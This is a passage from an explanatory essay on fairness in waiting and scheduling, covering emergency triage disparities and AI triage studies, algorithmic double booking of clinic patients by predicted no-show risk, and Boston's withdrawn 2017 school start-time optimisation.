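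Only about 14% of respondents said it frustrated them when others went first, and about 60% said it did not. The survey probably understates patients' frustration. Nurses handed out the questionnaire once patients had reached a consultation room, so it missed everyone who had already left, and the study excluded patients who were in severe pain or too aggressive. The link between seeing triage as correct and feeling that the wait was short may also run the other way, because people who get in quickly have little reason to doubt the nurse's judgement.

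### When staff depart from the rule

The rule explains every case of overtaking in the six-patient example. Sangal and colleagues examined 314,763 visits to two emergency departments of an academic medical centre between 2017 and early 2020 to find out how often staff break the rule.

They call each breach an unexplained queue jump. Suppose the free bed in the example goes to C instead of E. C has then jumped ahead of A, who has waited longer at the same level, and of E and F, who are sicker. C has not jumped ahead of B, who is less urgent. This measure is slightly wider than unexplained overtaking because it counts E and F, who arrived after C. An onlooker would notice nothing odd about C going before them.

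Staff passed over 28.8% of patients at least once for someone at the same or a lower urgency level. After adjustment for urgency, staffing and crowding, this happened 11% more often to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than to privately insured patients. It happened 5% more often to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients. The groups differed more in who went ahead of others at their own level, with Medicaid patients having 24% lower odds of doing so than privately insured patients.

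An unexplained jump can still be justified, because the patient may have got worse while waiting and the records did not capture that. People who came by ambulance made up 41% of all visits but 60% of those who went ahead of someone at the same level. Two-thirds of the patients who went ahead of someone sicker were at level 4. A separate area for minor cases would tend to produce that pattern even if nobody did anything wrong. But these explanations don't obviously account for the differences between groups.

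Sangal and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including staff bias and referrals from family doctors. They also suggest that privileged patients are more likely to expect quick service and to complain when someone is seen before them. Their complaints may then make quieter patients wait longer.

The researchers found no group differences among the most urgent arrivals, such as patients with strokes or gunshot wounds, whom staff treat according to fixed protocols. They take this as a reason to standardise more of triage. The inference is sensible, but these arrivals made up only 3.4% of visits, and a difference of 5% would be hard to detect in so small a group.

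Patients whom staff passed over were barely more likely to leave. Their odds of leaving rose by 2% when the patient taken ahead of them was at the same urgency level and by 3% when that patient was less urgent, and the 3% increase disappeared when the researchers included the busiest and quietest periods. If 5% of patients would leave anyway, 3% higher odds raise that to about 5.1%. This isn't surprising, because patients who don't know anyone's level can't tell whether staff are following the rule or breaking it. A hospital that cared only about keeping patients from leaving would have little reason to stop unexplained queue jumps. The stronger reason to stop them is that staff pass over some groups more often than others.

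The measure also assumes that triage levels are correct, but they are often wrong. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments that compared each patient's triage level with the care they turned out to need. Nurses overestimated urgency in 28.9% of visits and underestimated it in 3.3%. They underestimated Black patients' urgency about 19% more often than white patients'. A patient whose urgency is underestimated may wait for hours without any unexplained jumps in the queue, because everyone who goes ahead does so according to the rule.

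### AI triage in 2026

If nurses often misjudge urgency, a trained model might do better. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults, the models had a pooled score of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration, which means a model would rate a patient who deteriorated as higher risk than one who did not about 87% of the time. In all four studies that compared a model directly with another triage method, the model did better.

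A department using such a score must still choose how much risk counts as urgent before it can decide whom to move up the line. Ashour and El-Banna calculate that, under certain assumptions, AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 visits but would wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. Each wrongly escalated patient may be seen ahead of people who need care just as much. The reviewers conclude that the models are promising but not ready for routine use.

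Some hospitals already use AI tools for triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises triage nurses. Nurses using the tool were more accurate at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

Language models could also read nurses' notes, although these contain more than symptoms. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that these models handled missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than older machine-learning methods did.

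Emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested whether such details change a model's choice, in a study described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). They used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked three open-source language models which patient should go first, and all three did much better than chance at picking the one who would deteriorate.

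The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's record and asked the model again. In one comparison, the record described either an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" or someone with 17 visits in the past year. The team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording for the same idea, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

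UT Southwestern compares this with the way staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers". Yet in Sangal and colleagues' data, frequent visitors made up 17.6% of all visits and 16.7% of the patients whom staff passed over, so staff did not seem to pass them over more often than others once they had a triage level. Any human bias against them would have to lie mainly in the level they were given. The models showed no consistent bias for the racial, language and insurance groups that fared worse in that study. Replacing nurses' judgement with a model might therefore change who loses out without making triage fairer overall.

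The effects varied considerably between models, and the models only chose between two patients at a time rather than ranking a whole waiting room. The results are a reason to test each tool on a hospital's own past patients before using it, as Jarrett and colleagues recommend.

None of this shows whether patients would consider an AI-assisted order fair. Ashour and El-Banna set out to summarise accuracy, workflow, cost and equity, but not patients' views of the order. From the waiting room, AI triage looks like any other triage, because a nurse still comes to the door and calls a name. Patients might notice a difference when they ask why someone else went first. "He may be having a heart attack" is easier to accept than a risk score, although confidentiality often prevents staff from giving either answer.

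### Possible remedies

Batt and Terwiesch suggest hiding the queue by giving each triage level its own waiting room. Patients would see a smaller crowd and wouldn't notice sicker people arriving. The idea follows from their results, but they did not test it, and it wouldn't shorten anyone's wait. Hidden queues may also make patients feel forgotten, as 23% said they did in Geneva, where patients already waited in two semi-closed rooms.

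Announcing the expected wait has better evidence behind it. Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*. According to Northwestern University's *Boosting patient satisfaction in the emergency department* (2022), staff gave no estimate in the first week, an algorithm's estimate in the second, that estimate plus 20% in the third, and the estimate plus 40% in the fourth.

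Patients who heard an estimate of their wait reported 21% higher satisfaction on average, according to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*. But the algorithm's median estimate made no difference. Satisfaction was highest with a moderate overestimate, set at the 70th percentile, the time within which seven in ten patients would be seen. With a median estimate, half of the patients wait longer than staff told them to expect, which would explain why it didn't raise satisfaction overall. Each announcement was used in a different week, so other differences between the weeks may also have affected the results.

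A department could give a high estimate without seeming to lie by saying, truthfully, that seven in ten patients wait less than two hours. Batt and Terwiesch report a different objection from the American College of Emergency Physicians, which worries that people who need care will hear the number and leave. The experiment measured satisfaction, and a patient can be pleased to know the expected wait while still thinking the order unfair.

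Explaining the triage rule addresses the order in which patients are seen. Spechbach and colleagues recommend telling patients why they have their level and why others may go first, and their survey suggests that confidence in the triage decision matters a great deal. But they did not test such an explanation, and telling patients their level might start arguments with those who think it is too low, as almost half did in a study they cite.

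A general notice is not enough, either. The hospital Batt and Terwiesch studied had several notices, and patients still left when sicker people arrived. The notices may have contributed to this, since a patient who knows the rule has more reason to expect a longer wait when a sicker person comes in. More personal information might work better. In a field study at a medium-sized hospital, Westphal et al. (2022) gave patients details of the procedures ahead of them and the likely waits. They report that a sense of understanding and progress is essential to how patients experience the visit.

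A separate stream for minor cases can shorten waits and change how they feel, because patients with sprained ankles no longer compete with chest pain patients for the same beds. Odorizzi and colleagues recommend dedicated areas for minor cases, though their study did not test one. At the hospital Batt and Terwiesch studied, level 4 patients waited 1.3 hours on average, while sicker level 3 patients waited 1.9. The fast track probably contributed to this difference, and it may have looked unfair because both streams left the waiting room through the same door. A separate door with a sign might make a fast track as easy to accept as a supermarket's express lane, but none of these studies tested one.

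The clearest evidence on keeping patients from leaving is about starting their care sooner. Batt and Terwiesch found that when the triage nurse ordered a test, such as an X-ray, level 3 patients were 1.8 percentage points less likely to leave, even after the researchers accounted for nurses choosing whom to test. Level 5 patients were 4.3 points less likely to leave. The test did not shorten the wait, but patients may have felt that their treatment had begun. Ashour and El-Banna report that remote assessment on arrival was associated with reductions of 2 to 8 points in the share of patients who left, and that it also got patients a clinical assessment sooner.

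Batt and Terwiesch even mention the possibility of placebo tests, which might keep patients in the waiting room but would mislead them about their progress and use staff time that could be spent treating patients.

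## Clinic appointments: an unfair wait that patients cannot see

Patients in an emergency department can at least see who goes in ahead of them. A clinic patient with a 10:00 appointment sees only that the doctor is running late, and cannot tell that the clinic gave someone else the same time.

### How clinics double-book

Some patients miss their appointments without warning, which leaves the doctor idle while other people wait for a place. Flagel (2026) notes in *Prediction without intervention* that research on predicting these absences commonly reports that 10% to 20% of appointments are missed. A clinic can protect itself by booking two patients into one slot and expecting one of them not to come. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) explains that double booking does nothing for the patient who misses needed care, and that it causes delays and stress if both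 patients turn up.

Clinics therefore prefer to double-book people who are unlikely to come. A trained predictor estimates each patient's chance of attending, and an optimiser then arranges the day to minimise

cost = w₁ × patients' total waiting time + w₂ × doctor's idle time + w₃ × doctor's overtime

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much the clinic minds each of these.

In an invented example, a doctor has four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00 and five patients to fit in. Ann and Ben each have a 90% chance of turning up, while Carla, Dora and Ed each have a 50% chance. If the clinic gives Ann and Ben the same slot, both will come 81% of the time. If it pairs Dora with Ed, both will come only 25% of the time. So the clinic books Ann at 9:00, Ben at 9:30, Dora and Ed at 10:00, and Carla at 10:30.

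When Dora and Ed both come, one of them waits until 10:30. If Carla comes too, she waits until 11:00 and the doctor finishes half an hour late. Ann and Ben never wait. The table compares this schedule with one in which Ben and Carla swap places. Each patient's wait is averaged over the days when they turn up.

| Expected minutes | Carla last | Ben last |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's wait | 0 | 7.5 |
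| Carla's wait | 7.5 | 0 |
| Dora's and Ed's waits, each | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total waiting | 11.25 | 14.25 |
| Doctor's idle time | 24.75 | 27.75 |
| Doctor's overtime | 3.75 | 6.75 |

Putting Ben last makes all three measures worse, because he is likely to turn up when the doctor is running late. With equal weights, the total rises from 39.75 to 48.75 minutes, so the optimiser puts Carla last.

Dora waits only on days when she keeps her appointment, so the burden of the clinic's protection against absence falls on patients who were likely to miss their appointments but came.

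### Who the likely absentees are

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined what this method does when one racial group misses more appointments than another. It used records from a large specialty clinic on the American East Coast, covering about 40,000 appointments according to Jercich's *Study*, a trade-press report. Black patients at the clinic were more likely than others to miss an appointment. Under the best existing scheduling systems, the Black patients in the data waited about 30% longer than other patients.

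The 30% comes from applying such systems to the clinic's data, not from timing patients in its waiting room. It is a relative figure, so if other patients wait ten minutes, Black patients wait thirteen. That is a small delay on a single visit, but the same people can expect it at every visit. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) add in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* that in extreme cases a patient might not see the doctor at all.

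Samorani told Healthcare Brew (2023) that the probability of a no-show is "a little bit like a credit score". That probability partly reflects whether a patient can take time off work and pay for transport or childcare. The prediction may be accurate, but Samorani and colleagues start from the view that punishing Black patients for it is unethical.

The optimiser puts the risk of a delay where a delay is least likely, which arguably punishes no one, and patients who reliably attend seem to have some claim to a punctual appointment. But Dora loses time only when she has been as reliable as Ann. The predictor may also use her postcode, marital status and employment, so a patient who has never missed an appointment can get a bad slot because people like her have missed theirs.

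A bad appointment slot might also make patients less likely to come back. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that apparently encouraged clinics to double-book low-income patients. It warns of a cycle in which double booking leads to more missed appointments, which then lead to more double booking.

### Why leaving race out doesn't close the gap

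Removing race from the predictor's data may have little effect, because other items carry much of the same information. Suppose the predictor uses only whether a patient has missed an appointment before, and that 40% of Black patients and 20% of others have missed one. A clinic that double-books everyone with a missed appointment will double-book Black patients at twice the rate of others.

Samorani and colleagues tested several remedies, and Shanklin and colleagues report the results. The last column shows how much the schedule worsened on the clinic's own measure of cost.

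| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | about 30% | – |
| No individual predictions | 0% | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Protect the individuals who wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Protect the racial group that waits longest | not significant | 1% |

Dropping socio-economic data, such as postcode and employment, still leaves a 10% gap because patients' records of missed appointments also correlate with race. Dropping individual predictions removes the gap, but the clinic then can't tell Ann from Dora and often double-books two people who both turn up.

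A more accurate predictor wouldn't necessarily help either. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients of a "safety-net" health system in Texas, where 23% of appointments were no-shows. More than 142 organisations use the model. It rated a patient who would miss an appointment as higher risk than one who wouldn't only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted about 14% fewer absences than actually occurred among Black patients, and about 5% more among white patients. Correcting these errors would raise Black patients' scores and probably give them more of the bad slots.

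The model also overestimated how often high-risk patients would miss appointments. If Dora and Ed are double-booked and each comes 65% of the time instead of the predicted 50%, they both turn up on 42% of days instead of 25%.

### Protecting the group that waits longest

The most successful remedy leaves the predictor alone and changes what the optimiser tries to achieve. Samorani and colleagues replaced the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group expected to wait longest:

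cost = w₁ × waiting time of the worst-off group + w₂ × doctor's idle time + w₃ × doctor's overtime

This is one of a family of fairness objectives. The optimiser can no longer improve its result by moving waiting time from the better-off group to the worse-off one. If Carla, Dora and Ed are Black and Ann and Ben are not, the Black patients wait an average of 7.5 minutes under the original schedule and the other two wait 0. Swapping Ben and Carla changes these averages to 5 and 3.75 minutes.

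The swap raises the total cost by 23%, far more than the 1% in the study. With five patients there are few ways to arrange the morning, and both reliable patients are in the same group. A real clinic also has non-Black patients who often miss appointments, so the optimiser can presumably divide the bad slots among likely absentees of both groups with little increase in the total cost.

The version that protects individuals minimises the waits of the patients expected to wait longest, without using race. This probably makes the worst slots less bad without much changing who gets them, which would explain why an 8% gap remains.

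Patients who usually attend may lose out under this method. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris responds to this worry by calling the method "a rare win-win-win situation", which seems too optimistic. When a schedule cuts one group's waits without becoming more efficient overall, other patients must wait longer or the doctor must have more idle time or overtime. Ben, for example, waits longer after the swap. The study does show that the overall loss can be very small.

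A white patient who misses appointments because she has no car faces the same obstacle as Carla, but the race-aware objective doesn't protect her and may move her into a double-booked slot. The version that protects individuals would cover her, but it would be less efficient than the race-aware one and leave some of the racial gap.

### What the remedy requires in law and practice

The clinic has to record each patient's race and let the scheduling system use it. Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American rules restricted the explicit use of such data in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare. Federal guidance from 2019 advised against using race data in critical tasks such as diagnosis, but they thought scheduling might not count as a critical task. They cautioned that the law differs between sectors and jurisdictions.

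Ignoring race also carries a legal risk. The Regulatory Review summarises an argument by Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski that unintentional discrimination by healthcare AI may violate federal civil rights laws and the Affordable Care Act. Those laws might therefore apply to a schedule that disadvantages Black patients by accident, but they may not allow one that deliberately takes race into account, so a clinic would need current legal advice before using one.

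The method also faces practical obstacles. INFORMS describes it as suitable where there are two distinct groups, but some patients don't state their race, and clinics may serve several groups with different attendance rates. The method also requires an optimiser whose objective someone can rewrite, and a clinic has none if a receptionist looks at the risk scores and decides whom to double-book. Flagel describes a large American health system that shows the scores to its schedulers and leaves the response to each department.

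### A wait that gives patients nothing to complain about

Everyone in the example sees the doctor in order of appointment time. Dora and Ed have the same appointment time, so neither overtakes the other, whichever goes first. Counting overtakings would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Carla would probably assume that an earlier patient had a complicated problem. Ann and Ben have already left, and even if Carla met them, one morning's waits wouldn't tell her much. To see the pattern, she would need the waiting times and race of many patients over many days, and only the clinic has those.

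In this case, patients don't perceive an unfairness that exists. A survey that asked whether the clinic had treated them fairly would probably miss it, because patients can judge only from what they see. A question about the length of the wait might detect it, but only if the clinic compared the answers by race and enough of the affected patients replied. *What are we missing?*, a British critique of research on missed appointments, argues that the way such research recruits participants has silenced some patients. Samorani and colleagues used appointment data and did not survey patients, so the point about surveys is an inference from what patients can see.

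Complaints would be an even worse guide. Carla might complain that the doctor was late, but she can't complain about a score she doesn't know exists. A clinic that gets no complaints of unfairness could easily conclude that its scheduling is fair.

The clinic's own averages can also hide the problem. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* reports that overbooking could improve efficiency with only small, statistically insignificant increases in patients' waits. But an average doesn't show who waited. In the example, the efficient schedule adds an average of only 2.25 minutes per booking, but Carla, Dora and Ed do all of the extra waiting. To find the gap, the clinic has to compare recorded waits between groups, which it can do even if no one complains.

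### Reminders instead of double booking

A clinic can also use the score to help people attend. Developers of new predictors disagree about how to use them. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* proposes "strategic double booking", while Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, favour supportive outreach with safeguards for equity. Flagel mentions an American academic health system that rejected overbooking on equity grounds and tried outreach in 12 clinics. Missed appointments fell by 9% from the previous year, though there was no control group.

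Randomised trials give better evidence. Flagel cites a systematic review that found phone calls to patients likely to miss appointments reduced no-shows by a median of 39% across three trials. Text messages reduced them by 9% in a single trial of 158,669 appointments. The evidence for any effect of overbooking was of very low certainty.

A trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, also in Flagel's review, is the most relevant to the racial gap. Staff at a safety-net health system phoned patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. In the group assigned to calls, 33% of patients missed their appointments, compared with 36% of those given standard care. Among Black patients, the figures were 36% and 42%, so the calls narrowed the gap in attendance. Double booking based on the same score would have put these patients in worse slots, but the health system used it to give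 them extra help.

In a more recent trial, reminder calls made almost no difference. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, randomly assigned some high-risk patients with MRI appointments at a Zurich hospital to receive calls. Of the 274 patients staff tried to call, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the control group. Only 158 answered. Of those, 18.4% missed their appointments, compared with 26.7% of those who didn't answer, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway.

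*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) studied a pilot at an English hospital trust in which staff phoned patients, giving priority to those likely to miss their appointments, and could offer support such as transport or an interpreter. Support like this addresses some of the reasons people miss appointments, but the study didn't measure the effect of transport separately. In the first phase, three of the nine services had a statistically significant fall in missed appointments, and all three were also trying other measures. In the second phase, one of four services had a statistically significant fall, from 20.4% before the pilot to 19.1%, though its rate had risen to 22.2% in the first phase.

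Many staff struggled to fit the calls into their work and were unsure whom to phone. In the first phase, services called between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have called, so the pilot gives better evidence of how hard it is to make the calls than of what they would achieve if staff made them all.

Clinics may not need to predict absences to send reminders. Flagel notes that no study has directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. In a review of seven trials, text reminders sent without any prediction raised attendance by 14% relative to no reminders. A clinic could start with those and avoid scoring its patients.

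Even with reminders, clinics have a strong reason to double-book. In Tarabichi and colleagues' trial, a third of the patients assigned to reminder calls still didn't come. A clinic that overbooks then has to decide whose waits its optimiser should count.

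## Boston's school timetable: a plan that scored well and was withdrawn

In December 2017, Boston's school district published a new start time for every school. Parents could compare the new times with the old ones and see exactly what they stood to lose, whereas clinic patients can't see the scores that determine who waits. The new timetable did better than the old one on most of the district's own goals, but the district withdrew it fifteen days after publishing it.

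### Why one school's start time depends on another's

A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. Suppose three neighbouring schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs thirty buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three, but one school's pupils have to start at 7:30.

About three-quarters of Boston's high school pupils started before 8:00. The body clock shifts during puberty, which makes it hard for teenagers to get enough sleep before an early start. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start no earlier than 8:30. But if high schools start later, either younger children have to start earlier or the district has to pay for more buses.

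Most of the start times dated from 1990. That year's policy called for schools to rotate between early and late starts every five years, but the district never enforced it, according to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019). Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poorer high school pupils were more likely to start before 7:30.

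### How the optimiser chose start times

Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students at MIT won a competition that the district launched to improve its bus routes. They wrote two programs, one for routes and one for start times.

The routing program takes start times as fixed. It assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into trips, and prepares several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can serve other schools afterward. Its routes for Boston needed 530 buses, while the routes staff had drawn by hand needed 650. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in 2017 and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

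The second program chooses the start times. There are far too many possible timetables to work out bus routes for each one, so it estimates how easily buses could go from one school to another. If a bus can serve two trips in a row with a gap of g minutes between them, the pair gets the cost

c = −(1 − g / T)

where T is the longest gap that is still useful. If T is 30 minutes, a bus that can begin its second trip at once scores −1, and one with a 10-minute gap scores −0.67. A pair scores 0 if the gap is 30 minutes or more, or if the bus can't make the second trip in time. Lower totals mean fewer buses.

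Bertsimas and colleagues then combined transport with the district's other goals in a weighted sum, like the one in the clinic's scheduling system, and the district set the weights. The program starts from a timetable, picks one or more schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats until it finds no more improvements. This gives a good timetable, though not necessarily the best one.

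The district drew its main goals from a consultation that began in 2016. It wanted more high school pupils to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and transport savings that it could spend on classrooms. It also wanted these benefits distributed equitably. The program could also penalise any change to a school's current time. Bertsimas and colleagues say they explored this option with the district, but it was not one of the main goals.

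The district also mostly set aside parents' preferences. It had asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of one to seven. The team rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0, then averaged them, giving parents twice the weight of staff. The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but people disagreed widely even within a school, and each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district decided the average meant little and turned to the broader goals.

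The rescaling also hid how strongly people felt. If 7:15 was the worst time for two parents, its score was 0 for both, even if one only mildly disliked it and the other would have had to give up a job.

### Gains and losses on paper

The first two rows of this table come from CBS News' *More Boston Students Get Later School Day*, an Associated Press report. The third comes from *BPS Parent*, an article by Karp, a father who opposed the plan.

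| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in grades 7–12 starting at 8:00 or later | 27% | 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a 2019 account of the project, puts the savings at $12 million a year on top of those from routing, while Bertsimas and colleagues estimate up to $18 million.

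To achieve this, the district had to change the start times of 105 of its 125 schools. The median change was one hour, but 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Some schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Mendell Elementary would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

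The effect on racial differences is harder to establish. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that under the existing timetable 39% of white pupils started between 8:00 and 9:00, and that they were the only group for whom this was the most common start time. Under the plan, about 54% of every major racial group would have started in that hour. Education Week (2019) seems to put the existing share for white pupils above half, so it is unclear how much they would have gained.

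Three groups opposed to the plan, including the local branch of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation), said in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start school before 8:00 or after 9:00.

Both claims can be true, because one is about all pupils and the other only about younger ones. Suppose 40% of pupils are in the upper grades and 94% of those get a start between 8:00 and 9:00. They would account for about 38 of the 54 percentage points, leaving 16 points for the younger 60%, of whom only about 27% would get such a start. The district-wide average improved for every group largely because so many teenagers got a start in that hour.

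### From the vote to the withdrawal

In November 2017, Boston Public Schools told the School Committee, its governing board, that it had engaged about 20,000 people. The district's slides, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), list 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered the survey, 1,660 people who used an online form, and just over 400 who met with officials. Website views made up most of the rest.

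On 6 December, the committee unanimously approved the goals. The district published the times for individual schools the next day. A petition against them had more than 4,500 signatures by that Sunday and nearly 9,000 within two weeks. On 13 December, about 80 people testified against the schedule at a committee meeting, where parents carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". Two days later, Superintendent Tommy Chang promised to reconsider. On 22 December, he dropped the changes for the following year because, as GBH reported, they had disrupted families' schedules more than the district had intended.

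The district kept the new bus routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reported that the routing program was in its third year, and that staff ran it each summer and changed the results by hand during the year. Chang's officials had said the district would consider new start times later, but there is no sign that it has made such a sweeping change since. When schools opened in September 2026, *Parents, students approach Boston's first day of school with excitement* (Adame and Hassan, 2026) described late buses as a perennial issue.

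### What angered the parents

Some families stood to lose a great deal. Patrick Banfield, a father at Mendell Elementary, told WBUR that his five-year-old might have to spend eleven hours a day at school because he and his wife both worked. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* cites one after-school programme that charged more than $700 a month for two children from 3:25 until 6:00. Children whose school finished at 1:55 would have needed another hour and a half of care each day.

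Many parents supported later starts for teenagers and objected only to the change at their own school. High school families celebrated online. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. These reactions suggest that the size of individual losses mattered a lot.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. The plan would have moved the start of the day at the Henderson School, which takes many children with disabilities, from 8:30 to 7:15. Maggie Mancuso, who had three children there, was delighted that they would be home earlier. Roy Karp, who wrote *BPS Parent*, had a three-year-old daughter at the school who used a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse. He conceded that the change would affect him less than others because he was a stay-at-home father. He still attacked the plan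 publicly, and much of his article is about how the district made the decision.

The consultation covered general goals, and families learned their own schools' times only after the vote. Parents could agree that elementary schools should finish before 4:00 without imagining that theirs would finish at 1:55. Parents from the Boston Education Justice Alliance wrote in the Bay State Banner that nobody had asked whether they would support earlier elementary starts. Karp reported that the district's advisory council of special-education parents heard of the policy two days before the announcement.

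It is unclear whether showing people their times earlier would have helped. Joi Ito, an MIT professor who had co-signed an article criticising the changes, came to regard the plan more favourably after meeting the optimiser's designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that people who understood the plan's aims would have agreed that it was better on the whole. The Regulatory Review's essay suggests that too many families might have found it unacceptable however well the district explained it. Even if Ito is right, families might still have protested, because a parent can think a timetable is better for the city and still oppose the start time at one school.

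An earlier preview would at least have given the district a chance to correct mistakes. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and Henderson parents couldn't understand why their school didn't get one. After the announcement, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers, but offered no way to reconsider a single school's time. An exception for one school affects the others that share its buses, but the program could compare timetables in about half an hour, so the district could probably have told parents what effect an exception would have.

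Many parents also felt the district had treated them with contempt. The parents in the *Bay State Banner* wanted the discussion to start from respect for students and families. Karp called it insulting to describe the process as equitable. These complaints fit Tyler and Lind's theory that people look to a procedure for signs of their standing.

Families who gained from the plan went through the same consultation, but few of them seem to have complained about it. Perhaps procedure matters more to people who lose, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, or perhaps the families who lost criticized the process because they needed an argument against the result. The civil rights groups are a better test of whether the process itself mattered, because they welcomed later high school starts and still condemned it. After the district delayed the changes, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston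 Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* praised it for listening.

The optimiser's designers suspected that objections from better-off families had kept other families from being heard. They showed Ito a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although only about 15% of the district's pupils were. They also noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier areas. Response rates to the earlier survey had also been lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

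This may explain who filled the room, but it doesn't show that poorer families wanted the plan. The civil rights groups argued that an equal share of early starts burdens parents in low-wage jobs more, because they can't easily change their hours or pay for more childcare. The plan also wouldn't clearly have left white pupils as a group worse off, since by the district's figures their share of starts between 8:00 and 9:00 would have risen too. The clearer division was between families with teenagers and families with young children. We can't infer what most Black and Latino parents thought from a photograph or an advocacy group's statement, and a survey after the announcement would have been much more informative.

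### Losing a time one already had

According to Sleep Review, Chang had predicted that the schedule would be better for most families, and he may well have been right. If 900 families each gain half an hour that they value and 100 families each lose two hours, the net gain is 250 hours, but the 100 families who lose time are the ones who will come to the meeting to object.

The district's headline measures also did not account for how much a school's hours would change. Mendell Elementary counted as a success because its pupils would no longer finish after 4:00, and it would have counted equally if the plan had moved their finish time only to 3:30.

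In the waiting lines, people resented others being treated better. Boston's parents could be angry just from comparing the new timetable with last year's, which they had arranged jobs and childcare around. Changing the hours after families have made these arrangements causes them a real loss, even if the new hours would have suited them equally well from the start.

But the old timetable was also unfair, and it had lasted partly because the district ignored its own rotation rule. Protecting families from sudden losses would also have preserved the advantages of wealthier neighbourhoods. The Regulatory Review's essay accepts that more stability would have meant less equity in this case. Teenagers who started before 7:30 had been losing sleep for years, but no announcement had prompted their parents to protest. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer*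 (2018) points out that few parents had thought about teenagers' sleep and start times before the district commissioned the algorithm.

The district could have given existing times more weight. Ito notes that the designers could have ruled out extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) reports that officials in another district asked for start times to move as little as possible and for the changes to be spread equitably.

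The Las Vegas school district announced new start times in January 2026 for that autumn, so families had no more notice than Boston's. *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?* (Valley, 2026) reports that high schools generally moved from 7:00 to 8:30 and middle schools from 8:00 to 7:30, while elementary schools started slightly later. Parents raised similar objections about childcare, but the district went ahead. The typical loss was half an hour, which suggests that the size of the losses mattered more in Boston than the short notice.

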